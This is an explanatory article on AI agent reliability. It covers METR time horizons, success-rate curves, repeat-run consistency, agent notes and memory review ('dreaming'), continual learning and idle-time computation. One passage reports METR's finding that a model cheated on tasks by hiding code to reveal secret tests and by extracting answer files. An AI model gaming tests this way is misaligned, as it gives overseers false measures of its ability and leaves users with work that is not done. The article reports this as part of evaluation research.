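Unlike most agent work, a running total gives no sign that anything has gone wrong, and a model can split a long sum into parts and add them separately. The test also counted a run as failed after one mistake, even if the model later recovered. But Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests of web shopping, household tasks and research questions. A harness that deletes failed attempts from the record may therefore help a model that doesn't reason, though the agent could then repeat an attempt it can no longer see.

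### Twenty-seven hours at even odds

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long each task takes professional programmers, machine learning engineers and security specialists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, where the time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. Models that had to answer without written reasoning had a horizon of about 3 minutes in 2026.

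The 27 hours measure the task's difficulty, not how long an agent works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new fault that you can understand only if you remember the earlier ones. A developer therefore couldn't reach a high figure by stringing together a thousand one-hour problems.

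Few people would hand over a day's work at even odds, so the horizon at higher success rates matters more. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work it out. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, its success rate falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

$$S(t)=2^{-t/h}$$

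Here *h* is the 50% horizon. If *h* is 27 hours, the formula gives 80% success on 8.7-hour tasks and 99% on 23-minute tasks.

GPT-5's results fell short of this pattern. METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. A constant failure rate would then imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured figure was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord has since accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on. If so, agents do better than a constant rate predicts on tasks beyond the 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

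The usual way to allow for this is to add an exponent *K*, which is 1 for a constant failure rate and less than 1 for a falling one:

$$S(t)=2^{-(t/h)^K}$$

GPT-5's two figures give a *K* of about 0.67. The table applies the shape of GPT-5's curve to a 27-hour horizon. It also includes the logistic curve that METR uses, fitted to the same two figures.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
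| Constant failure rate | 8.7 hours | 23 minutes |
| Falling failure rate | 4.9 hours | 3 minutes |
| Logistic | 4.9 hours | 6 minutes |

Newer models may have a differently shaped curve, so the last two rows are only illustrations. Still, the 99% figure changes eightfold with the choice of curve, so a 50% horizon is a poor guide to near-certain success. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. It expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the others.

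A falling failure rate can be consistent with Sinha's finding that models make more errors as they go, because Ord's curve compares tasks of different lengths, while Sinha and colleagues followed the same task from turn to turn. Task length is also an imperfect guide to difficulty. If an agent can't do some tasks at all, however short, and can easily do others at any length, its success rate will drop early and then level off. METR's results for GPT-5 fit this explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

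### How solid the horizons are

The growth rate is better established than any particular horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the attempts in which people failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A consistent error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

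Long tasks are especially hard to calibrate because there are few of them and the time humans take to complete them is more often estimated. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its older set of tasks. The newer tasks are harder, which helps measure the longest horizons.

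The same proportional increase in a model's time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI rises with the time a human needs to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

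Some agents also pass tasks by cheating. METR found more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code containing the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs. When a user's agent is set to stop once the tests pass, cheating lets it stop before the work is done.

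Agents do worse on ordinary office and research work than on METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. METR likewise found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it.

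*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons from work inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's trend, and finds the estimates 33 and 41 times too long. The estimates project METR's horizons onto later models using a general index of ability, so part of the gap may be an error in the projection. The rest would be expected if agents depend on feedback, because an agent can use an automatic test to find out that it has failed but has no such check for whether a research memo has missed the point.

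### The same task, again and again

A horizon averages over many tasks and runs, whereas a business that uses an agent for refunds needs it to get the same kind of request right every time. The measure pass<sup>*k*</sup> gives the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of a task. If it succeeded in *c* out of *n* trial runs, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k=\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

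and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that succeeded in four of six runs would have a pass<sup>1</sup> of 67% but a pass<sup>3</sup> of only 20%.

Yao and colleagues introduced the measure in *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service conversations. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass<sup>8</sup> in the retail section was below 25%. Models have improved a great deal since, but Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved less than accuracy.

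METR's figures for GPT-5 illustrate what pass<sup>*k*</sup> adds. Suppose GPT-5 succeeded half the time on the third of tasks where its results were mixed. Its average success rate would be 50% and its pass<sup>6</sup> would be 34%, almost all from tasks it never failed. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would have the same average but a pass<sup>6</sup> below 2%. GPT-5 would score 0.67 on Rabanser's measure of consistency, and the other agent would score zero.

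To benefit from GPT-5's pattern, a user has to know which tasks are in the dependable third. Running a task a few times before automating it would show most of this. But METR's tasks all differ from one another, as real requests often do, and nothing marks a new task as dependable or not.

Short tasks also don't reveal faults that appear only after weeks of work. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson had agents run a simulated vending machine business, where they ordered stock, set prices and paid a daily fee. Each decision was simple, but the runs lasted more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. In some of these, the agent misread the delivery schedule or forgot an order, then drifted into irrelevant activity and rarely recovered.

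The collapses did not cluster around the point where the context window filled up, so lost memory doesn't seem to be the main cause. Once a wrong belief about a delivery was in the record, it could distort every later decision. Both models are now several generations old, and current ones may be less prone to this problem.

### Continuous work from separate calls

An agent that spends four hours on a program makes a long series of separate model calls, each starting from the record of earlier work. It has not been thinking continuously, although it looks that way. A different model could take over between two calls and continue from the same text. Anthropic's planner, generator and evaluator worked in much this way, passing their results to one another in files.

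Whether this amounts to persistent thought depends on what the record contains. While the full history fits in the context window and the harness keeps the earlier reasoning, each call has access to everything the previous calls wrote. Compaction breaks that continuity by replacing the history with a summary. Suppose the agent finds that one of the two tax calculations applies only to foreign orders and decides to leave it alone. If the summary includes only "fixed double tax in checkout", a later call may mistake the foreign-order calculation for a duplicate and delete it.

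A person who worked on the shop all afternoon would probably remember the exception without writing it down. An agent can undo a correct decision if the summary leaves the exception out.

Restarts also have advantages that continuous thought would lack. Removing the history reduced self-conditioning in Sinha's experiments, a clean context stopped Sonnet 4.5 from finishing too early, and Anthropic runs its grader in a separate context window so that the agent doesn't influence it. The best time to restart is after the agent has tested a stage, when the code and a short note contain what the next stage needs. In the middle of a difficult repair, much of the useful information is in half-finished reasoning that a summary is likely to drop.

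## Notes and memory kept between sessions

An agent that fixed a tax bug in a shop's software on Monday starts Tuesday's job with no record of the work unless a program saved one. To carry that experience into later sessions, the program can keep the full session log, the model can write notes, or developers can train the experience into the model's weights.

| Where | How it gets there | How a later session finds it | How to correct it |
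|---|---|---|---|
| Session logs | A program saves every message, action and result | By searching or rereading them | Nobody edits them, since they serve as the evidence for checking everything else |
| Notes and linked files | The model writes what it expects to need again | By opening the files, or because a program puts them in the first prompt | Rewrite the file |
| Weights | Training changes the numbers | No search is needed, because the weights take part in every forward pass | Train again, at the risk of damaging other knowledge |

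Logs are complete but long. If each job fills 100,000 tokens, a hundred jobs would fill a million-token context window ten times over, so a later session can only search them, which may not help much. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reported that letting agents search their old sessions had no benefit on software tasks, provided they had other sources of context. This finding went against the author's interests, since his or her company had built a product around session logs. Searching probably didn't help in part because the finished code already contains most of what the next session needs, while the log is full of abandoned attempts.

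### Choosing what to write down

The model has to choose what to write down before it knows what it will need in later sessions. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as the central difficulty, and a Chinese press account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), reports Anthropic's experiments in detail. The experiments cover only what Claude learns from experience and keeps between sessions, not compaction or changes to the weights.

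One experiment used a database task from Continual Learning Bench, in which Claude answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer, Claude receives the correct answer and can write a note. Every question starts a new session, and only the folder of notes carries over.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 left untested guesses about its mistakes scattered across files. Opus 4.7 merged its notes into one document and began marking which facts it had checked. Opus 5 was the first to test its guesses and turn them into rules, and it usually recorded the evidence for each rule.

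Average scores rose with notes from 0.564 to about 0.82 for Opus 5, from 0.655 to 0.838 for Opus 5.5, and from 0.644 to 0.833 for Sonnet 5.5, according to a Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (박, 2026). The notes nearly closed the gap between the older model and the newer ones. But this task suits notes unusually well, because the model gets an immediate grade on every answer and can test a new rule on the next question.

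Instructions made a large difference to the weaker model, Sonnet 4.6. It read its notes first less than half the time, and telling it to read them first and test its guesses nearly doubled its score. Sonnet 5 read its notes about nine times in ten without a reminder. But stricter rules could do harm, as when Anthropic told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures and both lost most of the benefit of having notes.

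The video game Pokémon Red is a much longer test of the same choice. After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders, including one for every battle, item and character it encountered. It had won one of the badges that mark progress in the game. Fable 5 had 9 files in 2 folders and had won four badges.

Sonnet 3.7's records kept going out of date, and it spent more and more of its effort reading and rearranging them. Around step 10,000 it started a fourth main folder, and over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 left out of its notes anything the screen would show, such as its money and position, and kept plans, routes and rules it had worked out.

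The two models are several generations apart, so Fable 5 would probably have got further no matter what notes it kept. A cleaner test would compare one model's progress with each kind of notes.

Tidy notes can also contain rules based on little evidence. After seven balls in a row failed to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, Fable 5 changed the timing of its button presses and caught it immediately. It then wrote a rule to change the timing after more than three failures. The timing may matter, but a single success is weak evidence, and every later session that reads the note will inherit the rule.

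### How a wrong note spoils later sessions

To progress in Pokémon Red, the player has to cross Mt. Moon, a cave system with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. Near the entrance, a one-way ledge leads back down to the earlier road. Claude used a nearby Pokémon Center, where players heal their creatures, as a landmark.

At some point, Claude wrote in its notes that the Center was east of the mountain. So when it left the building, it concluded that it had already crossed, and noted that Mt. Moon was done. A few steps later it fell off the ledge. Its navigation tool didn't show the drop, so it decided it had walked too far west, and it left the wrong location in its notes.

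In the run that continued with this note, Claude fell back to the earlier road three times. It then retreated to the previous town for supplies and had not reached the next city when the run ended.

A model without notes might make a mistake in one session, but it has a new chance to get the answer right in the next. Suppose a model misjudges some fact in 5% of sessions. Over 20 sessions without notes, it gets the fact wrong about once. If it records its answer in the first session and relies on that note in the other 19, there is a 95% chance that it is right in all 20 sessions and a 5% chance that it is wrong in all 20.

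The average is the same in both cases, but repeating the question no longer exposes the error. The agent with notes would get a perfect score on Rabanser and colleagues' measure of consistency even if it were wrong every time.

Notes therefore need a process that corrects them. Suppose a review after each session corrects a wrong note with probability *c* and spoils a right one with probability *d*. In the long run, the share of sessions that start from a wrong note is

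$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

If each review corrects half of the wrong notes and introduces errors into 1% of the right ones, the share of notes that are wrong settles at about 2%, which is better than the 5% error rate without notes. If each review corrects only 5% of the wrong notes and still introduces errors into 1% of the right ones, the share settles at about 17%, and the agent would do better to work out the fact afresh each time.

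In practice, too, outdated notes can be worse than none. Bronsdon (2026), in *The State of Agent Memory*, cites an experiment in which the facts changed after agents had recorded them. An agent that only ever added to its notes scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. Bronsdon also cites a survey of 435 papers on always-on agents, which found that research focuses more on storing and retrieving information than on repairing or discarding it.

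### Dreaming

Anthropic's review process, called dreaming, runs while no user is waiting. A program has Claude reread the logs of old sessions, compare its notes with them, and correct or reorganize the notes. *Agents that remember* (2026), an Anthropic workshop for developers, describes dreaming as consolidating past transcripts in batches.

Anthropic tried dreaming on the folder containing the note that placed the Pokémon Center on the wrong side of Mt. Moon. Claude compared the note with the log, found the mistake and rewrote the note. When it resumed the game with the corrected notes, it walked straight back to the mountain and then reached the next city.

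This is one example, so it doesn't show how often dreaming repairs a wrong note. The repair also depended on the log containing evidence against the note. If a user gives the wrong date for a meeting, the note and the log will both contain that date, so comparing them won't reveal the error.

Dreaming can also build a wiki, a set of linked pages that bring together what Claude has found about each topic. Anthropic tested this on about 350,000 internal files (some 420 million tokens) from Stainless, a software company it had bought. Over 128 sessions, agents running Opus 5 explored the files, wrote and merged pages, and checked the pages' claims against the original files. Anthropic then scored Claude's answers to 25 questions about the files.

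| What Claude could use | Criteria met (%) |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13 |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48 |
| Search alone | 53 |
| Search and wiki | 61 |

Even after 128 sessions, the wiki was a worse source than search on its own, so its value was in guiding the search. Eight points on 25 questions equals full marks on two more questions, which is a small basis for a general conclusion.

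The wiki also saved about 20,000 tokens per question, but building it took computation. If each of the 128 sessions used 500,000 tokens, for example, the savings would match the tokens used to build the wiki after about 3,200 questions.

The gain was larger on 24 company-merger questions, more than half of which required information from several files. Claude scored 87% with the wiki and 73% with search alone. In another legal task, search could find most of the required points in a single file, and the wiki did not clearly help. In a third, Claude turned 10 documents totalling 115 kilobytes into a wiki of 203 kilobytes, so reading the originals would have been quicker.

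Agents building a wiki together can also overwrite each other's work, as they did with a shared table of contract terms in a simulated company purchase. A legal brief based on that wiki covered only 41 of 57 required facts. Anthropic then had Claude study the failures, revise the instructions for building the wiki and start again. The new wiki gave each contract its own page, written by one agent, with the terms quoted word for word.

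*Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026) reports that coverage rose from 72% to 100%. But the revisions seem to have been based on failures on the same brief used for the final score, so a new set of contracts would be a better test of the instructions.

Some notes go into every session automatically, and errors in these do the most damage. They also take up space in the context window, and Claude follows long instruction files less closely than short ones. Claude Code therefore loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file, which serves as an index to the rest. Dreaming includes moving details into other files to keep the loaded part short.

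杨 also reports the problems that Anthropic considers unsolved. Writing notes takes computation away from the task. Dreaming needs additional computation, so it can't keep checking every note. Models are still poor at predicting what will be useful later, and false or outdated notes get through.

Anthropic ran all of these tests on its own models, and the independent evidence is less favourable. But theahura's main finding was about searching raw logs, and the experiment that Bronsdon cites used notes that nobody corrected, so neither tested a full review. theahura also tried automatically mining old logs, which is closer to dreaming, and found little benefit unless a person took part. That result was for software work, where the code may make most notes unnecessary. An independent test would have to compare the same agent with no notes, with unreviewed notes and with reviewed notes, on tasks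 where some of the facts change.

### ChatGPT's background memory

OpenAI uses a similar process in ChatGPT. When its memory feature launched in April 2024, ChatGPT wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a clear cue such as a request to remember a trip. The notes tended to go out of date. In April 2025, ChatGPT also began to use insights from past chats, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*.

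OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the process behind that change and a more capable version from 2026. A background program combines many past conversations into an up-to-date set of memories, so users no longer have to ask ChatGPT to remember things. It also revises old entries as time passes. For example, "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026", and when the user later asks for takeaway food, ChatGPT suggests places near their home.

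Users can read a summary of these memories and correct it. This check depends on users reading the summary, but it catches some errors that a comparison with the logs would miss, because the user may know that a statement in an old chat was wrong or was about someone else.

OpenAI tests whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and keeps up with changes over time, and it reports improvements on all three. These tests don't measure whether ChatGPT uses a memory where it doesn't belong, such as by listing vegetarian places for a vegetarian who asked for a steak restaurant for a friend's birthday.

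### Writing experience into the weights

A model can use its notes only by reading them as text in its context window. Updating its weights would let it use what it has learned without rereading anything. This is called continual learning, and Branwen found it missing.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, tested a temporary version of this. Their models contain fast weights, tables of fixed size that change as the model reads. To store a value **v** under a key **k**, a layer updates its table **S** by

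$$\mathbf S_{\text{new}}=a\,\mathbf S_{\text{old}}+b\,\mathbf v\,\mathbf k^{\top}$$

where *a* sets how much of the old table remains and *b* how strongly the new pair goes in. To look something up, the layer multiplies the table by a query.

The formula also shows how new knowledge can interfere with old. Suppose the table holds two pairs at full strength, with keys of length 1. Looking up the first key gives

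$$(\mathbf v_1\mathbf k_1^{\top}+\mathbf v_2\mathbf k_2^{\top})\,\mathbf k_1=\mathbf v_1+(\mathbf k_1\cdot\mathbf k_2)\,\mathbf v_2$$

so some of the second value leaks into the first unless the keys are at right angles. A table of fixed size has room for only a limited number of such keys. Ordinary weights carry a similar risk, because training on a new fact can change numbers that old knowledge depends on. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a model loses earlier abilities in this way.

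In Lee and colleagues' method, the model reads a text one window at a time. When the window is full, the model "sleeps" by running the window through its layers *N* times, updating the fast weights on each pass, and then deleting the stored keys and values. Later it must answer in a single forward pass, without access to the deleted text.

One task used Rule 110, a fixed rule for rewriting a row of zeros and ones. The model read four rows of 24 digits and later had to give the first digit of each row after 32 rewrites. With a single pass per window, it was right about 10% of the time, close to guessing. Accuracy rose to about 20% with two passes and more than 30% with three or four. The amount of text to remember was the same in every case, so the improvement came from the extra computation.

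They also fine-tuned two existing models on arithmetic word problems too long to fit in the window. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model (billions of weights) | Operations needed | One pass | Several passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet-Nemotron (2) | 6 | 74.2 | 81.2 (six passes) |
| Jet-Nemotron (2) | 8 | 35.1 | 38.8 (six passes) |
| Ouro (1.4) | 6 | 41.9 | 61.5 (four passes) |
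| Ouro (1.4) | 8 | 21.0 | 27.2 (four passes) |

The method makes training slower, roughly in proportion to the number of passes. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) points out that the test data were synthetic and built to require reasoning about deleted text, which leaves open how much the method would help models trained on ordinary web text. The fast weights start at zero for each new text, so the method can preserve information from earlier in a long document but not from earlier sessions.

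The ICML conference lists Lee's paper under its original title, *Language Models Need Sleep*, which is also the title of a different study aimed at lasting memory. In that one, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, use a model with several blocks of weights that update at different rates. A fast block might update ten times for each update of the next, slower block. Before new learning overwrites what a fast block holds, the model copies it to the slower one:

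1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of extra weights to the slower block.
3. It trains only these extra weights, so that the updated model imitates the model as it was before the update.
4. It applies the update and clears any extra weights that earlier rounds had added to the fast block.

The training in step 3 maximizes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E[r(y)]-\alpha\,D(\text{old}\,\|\,\text{updated})$$

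where *r* rewards the updated model when the text *y* that it writes matches the old model's, *D* measures how far apart their token probabilities are, and α sets the balance between the two.

Behrouz and colleagues add a second stage, which they also call dreaming, in which the model generates new training texts, some of which mix in unrelated knowledge. The program trains separate copies of the model on the most promising texts and rewards the model for texts that improve a copy's performance. Anthropic's dreaming instead compares notes with logs of real events and does not change the model's weights.

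They tested the copying stage by itself on models with 3 and 8 billion weights. In three text-sorting tasks where new categories kept arriving, the copying stage was more accurate than both keeping examples in the context window and an established method for protecting old weights. On long documents, results improved as the number of copying stages increased. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, an October 2026 post by Behrouz and Mirrokni, presents a sleep phase as a way to add new facts while limiting catastrophic forgetting.

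Training only the extra weights protects the slower block's existing knowledge, but each round of training requires more of them. Behrouz and colleagues suggest including them from the start and keeping them switched off until needed. A model that kept learning would eventually use them all, and would then have to add more or overwrite some of what it had learned.

Mistakes are also harder to remove from weights than from notes. Step 3 trains the model to reproduce what the old version would have written, whether or not it was true. If Claude had stored the location of the Pokémon Center this way, a developer couldn't correct it by editing a line in a file. They would have to notice the wrong answers, retrain the model and test whether the correction had damaged anything else.

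## Thinking while no question is waiting

A program can use idle time to review old sessions and correct what a model has already written. It can also prepare for questions nobody has asked yet, which is closer to what critics mean by background thought. If the lack of background thought makes answers worse, adding some should improve them, and several research teams have tried adding it since 2025.

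### Working before the question arrives

Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, start from the fact that an assistant often has the material long before the question. A coding assistant, for example, already has the code. They call the material the context *c* and the question the query *q*. Normally a model receives both together and spends a budget of *B* tokens reaching an answer *a*:

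$$T_B(q,c)\rightarrow a$$

In their method, the model first reads *c* alone, predicts what the user might ask, and rewrites the context as *c*′, with useful inferences added. When the question comes, the model answers from *c*′ with a much smaller budget *b*:

$$S(c)\rightarrow c',\qquad T_b(q,c')\rightarrow a$$

The test used mathematics problems split into a context and a final question, with the question held back. One context, from the American competition AIME, describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns removing either 1 or 4 tokens from a stack of *n*. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins.

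During idle time, a model can work through small stacks. With 2 tokens, Alice must take one and Bob takes the other. With 5, Alice leaves either 4 or 1, and Bob takes the rest. Continuing this way shows that Bob can force a win exactly when *n* has remainder 0 or 2 when divided by 5.

The question is then how many values of *n* up to 2024 let Bob force a win. With the pattern already in *c*′, the model only has to count 404 multiples of 5 and 405 numbers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, which makes 809. It would otherwise have to find the pattern while the user waits.

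On problems like this, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth of the answer-time tokens. Writing more drafts of *c*′ or using higher reasoning effort while idle raised accuracy by up to 13% on school problems and 18% on AIME, at a similar answer-time budget. Preparation also gave higher accuracy than sampling several short answers and counting a problem as solved if any of them was right.

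Several questions can share the same preparation. If it takes *s* tokens, *k* questions share it, and an answer-time token costs *t* times as much as an idle one, then each question costs

$$\frac{s}{k}+t\,b\quad\text{with preparation, and}\quad t\,B\quad\text{without it.}$$

Lin and colleagues set *t* to 10 because fast service for a waiting user can cost roughly ten times as much per token. On that assumption, asking ten questions about each context cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5.

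The saving depends heavily on the price difference between idle tokens and answer tokens. Suppose preparation takes 8,000 idle tokens and cuts each answer from 500 tokens to 100. If an answer token costs ten times as much as an idle one (*t* = 10), a single question costs 9,000 units with preparation and 5,000 without. With ten questions, the cost with preparation falls to 1,800 units each. If both kinds of token cost the same, ten questions cost 900 units each with preparation and 500 without.

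### Where preparation stopped helping

Lin and colleagues found larger gains on questions that were easier to predict from the context. They measured predictability by the probability that an older language model assigned to the question's wording. In one of the least predictable problems, Isabella and Pavel have 199 minutes to walk to a grocery store. They take 19 minutes to reach the library, 11 more to reach the park, and then twice as long as they have spent so far to reach the mall.

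A model can work out in advance that the people in the problem will have 109 minutes left at the mall. But the question adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee, which the model could hardly have predicted, so the answer is 61. The predictable questions were also simpler, so predictability may not explain the whole difference.

Preparation clearly helped three of the four reasoning models but did little for OpenAI's o1. Five parallel drafts of *c*′ usually worked better than ten. At their largest answer-time budgets, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did slightly better with ordinary reasoning than with preparation. Lin and colleagues suggest that *c*′ contains inferences unrelated to the question, which distract the model.

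The same thing happened in a more realistic test, in which an agent had to make 33 changes to open-source software. Studying related changes beforehand cut answer-time tokens by up to a third at low budgets, but at high budgets the agent did better without it. The score only compared the list of files the agent edited with the list the human programmers had edited, so it doesn't show whether the code worked. All of these models are now well behind the leading ones, so the exact figures probably no longer hold.

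### Guessing what the user will type

In a conversation, a model has a few idle seconds while the user reads and types. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, have the model guess several replies that the user might send and reason about each of them, a method they call proactive thinking. When the real reply *o* arrives, a program picks the closest guess *ô* and checks the reasoning written for it. It keeps each token *z* with probability

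$$\min\!\left(1,\ \ell\,\frac{p(z\mid o)}{p(z\mid \hat o)}\right)$$

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier conversation and reasoning, and ℓ sets how lenient the check is. At the first token that fails, the model takes over and continues the reasoning itself. The check is meant to keep only reasoning that the model might have written anyway, so the method should save time without making answers better.

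The results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, fit that expectation.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary reasoning (%) | Accuracy, proactive thinking (%) | Wait, ordinary (seconds) | Wait, proactive (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing an object with yes-or-no questions | 81.1 | 82.7 | 2.15 | 1.03 |
| Diagnosing a simulated patient | 46.7 | 47.4 | 2.56 | 1.43 |
| Finding out what a user really wants | 83.0 | 83.7 | 3.04 | 2.32 |

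The wait fell by about half when the user could answer only yes or no, but by just a quarter when users described what they wanted. When Wang and colleagues gave the model only wrong guesses in the object game, the wait rose to 2.56 seconds, longer than with no preparation, but accuracy stayed at 83.0%.

The method uses more computation in total because the program throws away most of the reasoning. The waits were calculated from assumed speeds for typing and generating text, and the users were simulated.

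### Planning while a tool runs

Agents also have to wait for web searches to return or programs to finish. *IdleSpec* (2026) tests whether a model can use this time well by drafting plans for its next step. Some plans are for the case where the tool returns something useful, and others take a different approach in case it doesn't. Once the result arrives, the model reads all the plans as suggestions and decides what to do.

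The program uses two counts, α and β, to choose which kind of draft to write. Both start at 1. After each result, the model forecasts whether the next step will go well, and the program adds one to α if the forecast is favorable or one to β if it isn't. It then draws a number from the Beta(α, β) distribution and writes a draft that assumes success if the number is above one half. After three favorable forecasts and one unfavorable one, about 81% of drafts assume success.

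The table compares this with Lin's method and with an agent that does nothing while it waits. The scores are average percentages on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that involve web searches and files, and on 50 questions that need several searches each.

| Model | No idle work | Lin's method | Drafted plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 30.9 | 31.0 | 35.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2 | 29.4 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5 | 50.1 | 55.6 |

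Lin's method was designed for a fixed document and a predictable user, but a search result is much harder to predict. With Qwen3.5-4B, the prepared notes included made-up details that misled later reasoning. A plan for both outcomes is safer because it doesn't require the model to guess the result correctly.

Another comparison in *IdleSpec* shows that the gain comes from the extra planning itself. On GAIA's middle level, Qwen3.5-4B scored 26.4% with no extra planning, 31.8% with plans drafted during idle time, and 32.2% when it planned after each tool result instead. Doing the planning during idle time halved the answer-time tokens, from about 12,200 to 6,000. Planning at both times raised the score to 35.3%.

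In a test with a 24-hour limit, drafting plans raised the number of machine learning competitions in which the agent won a medal from eight to ten out of 22 (36.4% to 45.5%).

### When idle work can make an answer better

Idle work on a fixed context can't beat the best use of unlimited time after a question arrives, because the model can do the same work then, knowing the question. In practice, without a prompt from a program, a model may skip useful work, as the plain agents in *IdleSpec* did, but a program can also give that prompt after the question arrives.

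A limit on answer time changes this. The accuracy gains that Lin and colleagues found are an example, because they compared models at similar answer-time budgets. The sleep method of Lee and colleagues is the extreme case, because it allows only one forward pass for the answer. In another of their tasks, the model read a shuffled list of links forming a circle and later had to say which point came a certain number of links after a given starting point. Within the training budget, only the model that made four passes over the list during "sleep" began to improve on questions that required following 16 links. A voice assistant has a similar time limit if its users won't wait more than a second.

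Idle work can also collect information that won't be available later. A program that checks a web server every minute can save a 3 a.m. error message that the server deletes by morning. Without that copy, a model asked about the error at 9 a.m. couldn't recover the message by reasoning. If the information stays available, though, the model can look it up when someone asks, so fetching it early only saves time.

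The third possibility is that nobody would have asked. In *Anticipate and Learn*, Hu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built an assistant, ProAct, that predicts what its user will need next and searches for it between messages. In one of their 200 invented scenarios, a young analyst asks how much the employer adds to retirement savings. The analyst will probably also need to know how to enrol, so the assistant can look that up in advance.

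They compared ProAct with an assistant that did nothing between messages and one that searched without predicting any needs.

| Measure | No idle work | Search without prediction | Search for predicted needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs were met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Needs met by the end (%) | 89.2 | 90.5 | 95.6 |
| Claims without support (%) | 13.2 | 12.4 | 9.5 |
| Extra tokens per scenario (thousands) | 0 | 69.8 | 111.8 |

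Searching without a prediction used nearly 70,000 tokens per scenario and saved almost nothing. The full system used more tokens, but it also did better when Hu and colleagues gave both versions the same number of searches. Raising that number from 4 to 16 increased the share of needs the full system anticipated from 25% to 43%, but the number of turns stopped falling steadily.

The test favours anticipation because Hu and colleagues wrote predictable follow-up needs into every scenario, and the simulated user skips any question the assistant has already covered. Unrequested information might irritate a real user. Still, the assistant that did no work while idle left about a tenth of the needs unmet, and faster answers alone wouldn't have fixed that.

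### Branwen's daydreaming loop

ProAct looks for needs that follow from the conversation. Branwen wanted a model to find ideas that no conversation would lead to. In *LLM Daydreaming*, he suggests that the human brain may keep combining memories in the background and bring the rare interesting result to conscious attention. He presents this as a guess about the brain and describes a version for language models:

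1. A program picks two pieces of text at random from a large store.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy or a research question.
3. A second call to a model acts as a critic and scores the idea for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. The program adds the best ideas to the store, where later rounds can combine them with others.

Branwen thinks this could work because recognizing a good idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than inventing one. The search would be large because a store of *N* notes contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs. With 10,000 notes, that is about 50 million pairs, and each idea the program saves adds about 10,000 more.

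He puts the cost at up to 20 times that of ordinary use, based loosely on the share of its energy the human brain uses when it seems idle. He also says a good solution might cost a hundred times as much per task as the model alone. Few users would pay that for an occasional insight, so he expects AI companies to run such loops themselves and train cheaper models on the results.

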